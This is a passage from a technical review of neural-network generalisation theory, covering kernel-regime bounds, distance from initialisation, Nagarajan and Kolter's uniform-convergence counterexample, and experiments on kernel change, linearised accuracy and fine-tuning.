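
The constants are large, though. For a linear target and inputs spread evenly over the sphere in ten dimensions, $\mu=0.025$ and $\mu'\approx0.017$. With these values and $\delta=0.01$, the theorem applies only above about 20 million examples.

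Analyses based on the NTK margin $\gamma$ do not use the smallest eigenvalue. If a data set contains the same image twice with the same label, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, but the duplicate does not change $\gamma$. The source-condition rates for regression depend on the smoothness of the target and on how fast the eigenvalues decay, not on the smallest eigenvalue.

The margin can still shrink as data accumulate, even with clean labels. If two inputs at a small angle $\varphi$ have opposite labels, then $1/\gamma^2$, and therefore $y^\top K^{-1}y$, is at least about $2\pi/\varphi$. If the two classes touch, the smallest such angle keeps shrinking as data are added, so this lower bound grows. Belkin and colleagues make a similar point for smooth kernels, where a rule that jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ has no finite RKHS norm.

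### Measured distances

To measure how fast the distance grows with sample size in practice, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on handwritten digits, using training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1, and stopped when the score of the correct class exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training examples.

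The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. Both quantities appear in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and in a related one by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli, McAllester and Srebro. These bounds grew like $n^{0.68}$, while the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$ over the same range.

| Training | Distance | Bounds | Test error |
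|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one example per step | $n^{0.4}$ | $n^{0.68}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| Cross-entropy, 32 examples per step | – | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.44}$ |
| One hidden layer of width 50,000 | – | $n^{-0.07}$ | $n^{-0.35}$ |
| Squared loss | $n^{0.35}$ | – | $n^{-0.38}$ |

Centring the norm ball somewhere other than the initial weights wouldn't help much. When two networks were trained from the same initial weights on independent samples, the distance between them grew with $n$ much as their distance from initialisation did. With $n$ fixed at 16,384, smaller batches, which make the training steps noisier, lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

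These networks were not in the kernel regime, where the spectral norms hardly change during training. The growth of the bounds therefore doesn't carry over to that regime, but growth in the distance might. If it did, and $B$ grew like $n^{0.4}$, a bound of order $B/\sqrt n$ would shrink like $n^{-0.1}$. Ten times more data would then lower the bound by 21 per cent and the test error by 63 per cent.

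Under the squared loss, part of the norm growth may come from cancelling the network's random initial output. Marreddy and Liu measured the squared distance the weights move to do this and found it proportional to $n$.

### A sample that defeats the class

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence could succeed with a better-chosen function class. They took the smallest class that could work, which contains only the functions that training returns, and constructed an example in which uniform convergence fails even for this class.

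Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and its direction gives the label $y$. The noise part is a Gaussian vector in $D$ dimensions with a squared length of about 32, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. A linear classifier starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase $y_if_i$ on every training example. Its weights on the signal part become $2nu$, and its weights on the noise part become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

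The next table shows the resulting values of $yf$ for $D=1{,}000\,n$. Each total varies by about 1, because the noise vectors aren't exactly orthogonal.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | $-32$ | $-28$ |

The classifier fits the training data and misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 fresh examples. But it misclassifies every modified example in a set made by reversing the sign of the noise part of each training example and keeping the labels.

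A uniform convergence bound may ignore a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples, so one might hope to exclude the reversed samples as unlucky. Gaussian noise is symmetric, however, so reversing the noise in a random sample $S$ produces a sample $S'$ with exactly the same distribution as $S$. Whichever samples the bound ignores, each of these statements fails with probability at most $\delta$:

- The bound covers $S$.
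- The bound covers $S'$.
- The function learned from $S$ has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$.
- The function learned from $S$ misclassifies all of $S'$.

If $\delta<\frac14$, all four hold at once with positive probability, so at least one such $S$ exists. The function learned from $S$ belongs to the class, because the bound covers $S$. The bound also covers $S'$, where this function has an error of 1, while its test error is at most $\varepsilon$. The largest gap over the class is therefore at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the bound is nearly vacuous even though the classifier has a very low test error.

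The theorem holds when $D$ is at least a constant times both $n\log(n/\delta)$ and $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a version for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer, equivalent to a linear model on random features.

For ReLU networks, they have an experiment, not a theorem. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to separate two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified all of them. When the outer radius was 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified all the moved points correctly.

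### What the construction means for the kernel bound

The linear example is itself a kernel method with a fixed kernel, so one can insert it into the formula for the main term. The noise vectors are almost orthogonal, which makes the kernel matrix close to 32 times the identity, plus a small signal part along $y$. This gives $y^\top K^{-1}y\approx n/36$ and a trace of about $32n$, so the main term is

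$$\frac{2\sqrt{(n/36)\times32n}}{n}\approx1.9 .$$

The distance-based guarantee is thus vacuous here too, and we can tell this before training by computing it. But when $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is much smaller than $n$, with the kernel scaled to a unit diagonal, the ball around initialisation is already a class with a small gap on almost every sample, so no construction of this kind can exist in that case. The theorem rules out a better function class for problems where the ball fails, but it doesn't invalidate the bound for problems where the ball works.

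The example also changes as $n$ grows, with the noise gaining dimensions and the signal getting weaker. For a fixed input distribution and a target with a finite RKHS norm, $y^\top K^{-1}y$ never exceeds the square of that norm, and the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

### One-sided bounds and stability

A generalisation guarantee only has to rule out a test error much larger than the training error. The function in the construction has an error of 1 on $S'$ but a tiny test error, so its gap is in the opposite direction. The theorem therefore does not rule out a one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to get one from existing tools. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which grow as a randomised predictor moves away from a distribution fixed in advance, control the gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that one standard way of applying such bounds to a single network gives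 at least about 0.22 in the linear example.

Localised bounds cover only functions with low loss on the given sample, so when the sample is $S'$, they exclude the function learned from $S$. This removes the logical obstacle, but the usual localised bounds still depend on the complexity of the whole ball, which is too large in this example.

The stability argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't involve evaluating the classifier on $S'$. Replacing one training example lowers $yf$ on that example from about 36 to about 4, so the expected gap under the logistic loss is only about 0.03.

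### Bounding a nearby predictor

Another reply keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a different function. For a trained predictor $f$ and any surrogate $g$, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the gap between test and training loss into three parts:

$$\bigl[\text{test}(f)-\text{test}(g)\bigr]+\bigl[\text{test}(g)-\text{train}(g)\bigr]+\bigl[\text{train}(g)-\text{train}(f)\bigr].$$

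Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. In the linear example, $g$ can be the classifier without its noise weights, which still classifies every training example correctly and belongs to a very small class. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this classifier and objected that a bound for it wouldn't fully explain the original one. The decomposition makes the missing step explicit: a separate proof that the noise weights hardly affect predictions on fresh examples.

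Negrea and colleagues work out a similar case in which the inputs are strings of bits and the learner is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. They construct their surrogate by replacing the first $k$ bits of every training input at random and averaging over the replacements. With 100 bits and 10,000 examples, their bound is about 0.14 for $k = 20$ and about 0.0001 for $k = 30$.

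The second application concerns noisy labels. In linear regression with more features than examples, the surrogate for the shortest exact fit is the shortest exact fit to the same data without the label noise. The surrogate does not fit the noise, so its training loss is about $s^2$, and the noise no longer inflates the norm of the function class. The expected test loss tends to $s^2$, the lowest possible, if the input distribution is benign, which roughly means that a few strong directions carry the signal and far more than $n$ weak directions absorb the noise. By contrast, if a class contains the original predictor with probability above two thirds, its expected gap does not settle at or below $1.5\,s^2$.

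These results concern linear models and the bit-string example, so extending them to a trained network would require proving that the network follows its linearised model. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) avoids uniform convergence for networks in the kernel regime. It compares the trained network with a hypothetical one that follows gradient flow on the true distribution instead of the sample. The excess risk depends on how far apart the two networks are and on how well the hypothetical one approximates the true regression function.

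If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and the regression function is bounded, the network can provably reach both a training loss and an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$, even with noisy labels. The sample size, dimension and width must be large enough, and the training time must be at least of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

That time is too short to fit the noise if $n$ is much larger than $d$. Suppose the kernel is constant with a unit diagonal, and the loss is the squared loss used here. Then the eigenvalues of $K/n$ average $1/n$, so by Jensen's inequality at least a fraction $e^{-2S_T/n}$ of the squared noise remains unfitted on average. Fitting the noise therefore takes a time of order $n$. This is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' remark that the dimension need only grow logarithmically, unless training runs much longer than the minimum they state.

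They also cite several negative results on exact fitting of noisy data in a fixed dimension. Where those results apply, the growing norm reflects a real worsening of the predictor as it fits the noise, and stopping early is the right response. In high dimensions, exact fitting can be harmless, and the distance from initialisation is then misleading. Of the three objections, only label noise still limits the distance bound throughout the kernel regime, whenever training continues until the network fits every label. The vanishing eigenvalue mainly affects how much width and training time the proofs require, and Nagarajan and Kolter's construction applies only where $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is already comparable to $n$.

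## What has been measured in networks of practical width?

In wider networks, the weights move less relative to their starting values and the kernel changes less, as the theory predicts. But image classifiers that perform well are usually not in the kernel regime. When Chizat and colleagues forced two standard classifiers into that regime, test accuracy fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 and 2019, and none tests the whole argument from norm growth to test error.

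### Layer balance

Du and colleagues tested the norm-growth law on a three-layer ReLU network with hidden layers of width 100. They trained it under the squared loss on 1,000 data points, each with 1,000 dimensions. Each layer started with a squared norm of about 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the squared norms were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. They had grown by almost the same amount, although the layers have 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 weights respectively.

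According to the paper's text, the gaps between the norms of adjacent layers never exceeded 0.14, but the first two printed norms differ by 0.86. The first is printed as 42.90, which may be a misprint for 43.90, since that would give a gap of exactly 0.14. For the run with unequal starting norms, the text gives a limit of 9, but the printed norms differ by 9.85. Even if the printed norms are right, the layers in the first run are balanced to within 2 per cent.

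This supports the balance law for small finite steps, but not in the kernel regime, because every squared norm grew more than four-hundredfold. Testing the kernel-regime prediction that each layer's squared norm grows by $y^\top K^{-1}y$ would take a different measurement. If a hidden layer of width 1,000 starts with a squared norm of a million and gains 10, one has to compare the squared norms before and after training to better than one part in 100,000.

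### Movement and width

As described in the first section, Lee and colleagues measured a fall in relative movement, which agrees with the theory. But their conditions were favourable, because they trained on only 128 images, with full-batch gradient descent and the squared loss.

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer under more ordinary conditions, using 13 widths from 8 to 32,768 and three standard image data sets. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and no weight decay, and stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 passes through the data.

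On CIFAR-10, the norm of the hidden layer's weights fell and then rose as width increased, because wider networks start with a larger norm. The hidden layer's distance from initialisation fell with width. In the output layer, both the norm and the distance fell with width. The two were nearly equal, so the starting weights mattered little there.

A falling distance doesn't prove that the kernel stays constant. These networks don't divide by $\sqrt m$, so the kernel matrix $K$ depends on the width, and so does the predicted distance $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$. The angle between each neuron's starting and final weight vectors is more informative. In the narrow networks, the two vectors were mostly close to orthogonal, as two unrelated vectors with 3,072 entries (the number of inputs for a CIFAR-10 image) would be, so training had largely replaced the starting weights. In the widest networks, the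 two vectors were almost aligned.

The networks therefore got closer to the kernel regime as they widened, but 128 neurons were already enough to fit the training data with no errors. Weights can still move a long way in a network that is far wider than it needs to be to fit the data.

Deeper networks showed a similar pattern. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks with four hidden layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The distance from initialisation mostly stayed constant or fell as the width grew, though at very large widths it sometimes rose slightly, roughly like the logarithm of the width. The distance also grew with the number of training examples, as in the previous section's experiments.

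The distance was larger when more of the labels were random, and the increase was steeper with more training examples. Kernel theory also predicts a larger distance for random labels, because they have larger components along the eigenvectors of $K$ with small eigenvalues. The effect did not require the networks to be in the kernel regime, so distance may be a useful measure of how hard the labels are to fit even where the formula for it fails.

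But this doesn't automatically give the generalisation guarantee. For deep networks without nonlinearities, Nagarajan and Kolter proved a complexity bound that depends on the distance $D$ but not on the width. The bound contains the factor $(D+1)^L$, which is about 160,000 for five layers and a distance of 10. In the kernel regime, the complexity is proportional to $D$.

### Does the kernel stay constant?

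Lee and colleagues also measured how much the kernel matrix changed during training on the 128 images. Their theorem guarantees that the change shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$, but in the experiment it shrank at a rate closer to $1/m$.

The one-hidden-layer network with fixed output signs suggests why. About $\sqrt m$ of its $m$ neurons can switch on or off at a given input. Neurons with opposite output signs move in opposite directions, so about as many switch on as switch off, and their effects on the kernel largely cancel.

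The random kernel at initialisation differs from its infinite-width limit by order $1/\sqrt m$, which is more than the kernel changes during training. A network's own starting kernel therefore predicts its training better than the infinite-width formula does. Lee and colleagues saw this in a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 photographs of horses and planes.

Their largest experiment used all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network, a convolutional network with skip connections. Each layer had 1,024 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width. They trained both the network and its linearised model with momentum under the squared loss, with eight images per step. The two models' outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close throughout training. The researchers suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in the kernel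 regime.

That conclusion seems too strong. The experiments used learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation, whereas practitioners choose the rates that give the best test accuracy. The gap between a network and its linearised model also grew with the size of the data set, so larger data sets need wider networks to keep that gap small.

The choice of loss also affects the gap between the network and its linearised model. With cross-entropy loss on the full set of handwritten digits, some outputs kept growing late in training. If the two models had already diverged by then, the gap became much larger.

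The more recent measurements described earlier also show the kernel changing in small networks under ordinary conditions. Plenk and colleagues saw this under cross-entropy with hard labels, and Jiang, Cohen and Li saw it at larger learning rates. Both groups used networks much smaller than current language models.

### True and random labels

The most direct test of the test-error guarantee is the experiment by Arora and colleagues described earlier. The main term of their bound, $\sqrt{2\,y^\top K^{-1}y/n}$, rose with the test error as they replaced more of the training and test labels with coin flips. They trained only the hidden layer, by full-batch gradient descent from small starting weights, which is close to the setting of their theorem except that the theorem needs a width far larger than their 10,000 neurons. The result is a success for the theory because one can compute the main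 term without training a network.

It is also a fairly easy test. Random test labels make some errors unavoidable, so the test error has to rise with the share of random labels. The main term has to rise too, because its square is a weighted average of the values for the true labels and for random ones. If $p$ is the share replaced, the expected value is

$$\mathbb E\left[y^\top K^{-1}y\right]=(1-p)^2\,y_*^\top K^{-1}y_*+p\,(2-p)\operatorname{trace}(K^{-1}),$$

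where $y_*$ is the vector of true labels. Any measure that gives random labels a higher value than true ones would pass this part of the test. A harder test would compare data sets whose labels are all correct but follow more or less complicated rules.

The measure ranks the labels correctly, but the bound can also be so large that it is vacuous. By the earlier calculation for noisy labels, its main term exceeds 1 once more than about 13 per cent of the labels are random.

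Neyshabur and colleagues proved a generalisation bound for networks with one hidden layer that depends on the hidden layer's distance from initialisation, multiplied by the norm of the output layer. On CIFAR-10, test error kept falling as they widened the network well beyond 128 neurons. Their bound also fell, up to networks with about 100 million weights, while the other norm-based bounds they computed eventually rose.

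The bound was too large to be useful, however. Bounds of this kind have the form $\sqrt{C/n}$, and the computed capacity $C$ was much larger than the number of training examples $n$. Lei and Xie's 2026 bound stayed below 1 at even larger widths, but on an easier two-class task.

### What the kernel regime costs in accuracy

Chizat and colleagues multiplied the output of VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, by a factor $\alpha$ ranging from 1 to $10^7$. They subtracted the initial output so that the output was zero when training began. The larger $\alpha$ is, the closer the network is to its linearised model. To check this, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training. As $\alpha$ grew, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped substantially and then levelled off.

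To make the linearised models as good as possible, they next multiplied the number of channels by 8 in VGG-11 and by 7 in ResNet-18, a residual network, and tuned the learning rates separately for ordinary and linearised training. At $\alpha=10^7$, the same neurons were active before and after training.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% | 10.2 points |
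| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% | −0.7 points |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% | 8.4 points |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% | −1.7 points |

The linearised networks don't overfit. Their training and test accuracies are almost equal, so a bound on the gap between training and test error could hold comfortably for them. Their loss of accuracy comes entirely from failing to fit the training data, and a generalisation guarantee doesn't limit the training error.

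This poor fit is surprising because a linearised model with far more weights than examples can normally fit any labels. Chizat and colleagues attribute it to poor conditioning, which means that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix differ enormously in size. The parts of the labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues would take far too long to learn. Cross-entropy training, which they used for the networks in the table, has the same problem as training with the squared loss.

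The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurate these kernels would be if training ran to the end. Other fixed-feature methods do much better. Chizat and colleagues list two that reach 82.3 and 84.2 per cent on the same data, and cite a linearised convolutional network with a purpose-built architecture that reached 77.4 per cent. Some of the accuracy loss in the table thus comes from the architectures tested rather than from the kernel regime itself. But the ordinary networks are still at least 5 points more accurate than all of these methods.

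Chizat and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that avoids the complications of image data. They generated labels with a ReLU network of three hidden neurons on 100-dimensional inputs, and trained wider networks to reproduce them. The test error grew with the width when they divided the output by $\sqrt m$, but stayed close to zero when they divided it by $m$, which lets the neurons move.

This happens because the labels here depend on only three directions in the input space. If a network's neurons can move, training turns some of them towards those directions, whereas a network in the kernel regime has to approximate the labels with the random directions it started with.

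Chizat and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, whose residual network closely followed its linearised model on the same images. Lee and colleagues chose the width, loss and learning rate so that the two models would agree, but agreement alone doesn't make either model accurate. Chizat and colleagues tuned the ordinary network for accuracy. They accept that very wide networks with standard initialisation enter the kernel regime, and argue only that the networks which perform well are far from that limit.

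### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further on a new task. It is a natural setting to look for kernel behaviour because the network starts with useful features and may need to change very little.

Most of the distance formulas still hold if the pretrained weights replace the random ones and $K$ is the kernel matrix at the pretrained weights. Under the squared loss, if the pretrained network's outputs start halfway from zero to the labels on every example, the squared distance is a quarter of what it would be if they started at zero.

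The theorems about a constant kernel assume independent random starting weights. Pretraining destroys that independence, so only experiments can show whether the kernel stays constant during fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2023) studied 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves like a kernel method if a prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word, as in pretraining.

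The penalty described earlier can also keep the weights close to their pretrained values, if it is centred on those values. The resulting limit on the distance is proportional to the square root of the starting loss, so a good pretrained model makes it tighter. For $\beta=0.01$, the limit falls from 11.8 to 4.5 if the starting loss is 0.1 instead of $\log2$.

A ball around the pretrained weights is a valid function class as long as the fine-tuning examples were not in the pretraining data, which can be hard to check for models trained on much of the internet. Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If the kernel has ones on its diagonal, the weights of the linearised model must move a distance of at least 1 to change any output by 1.

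The next table shows the full bound from earlier, evaluated at this smallest useful distance with a failure probability of 0.01 and no linearisation error. The last column is the maximum amount by which the test loss can exceed the training loss.

| Fine-tuning examples | Complexity term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

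With 64 examples, the guarantee is almost uninformative, however good the pretrained model is. Most of the bound comes from the confidence term, which hardly depends on how far the weights move. People often fine-tune language models on a few dozen examples without serious overfitting, and this bound is too weak to explain why. With thousands of examples it could be informative, provided the kernel stays constant and the weights move only a short distance.
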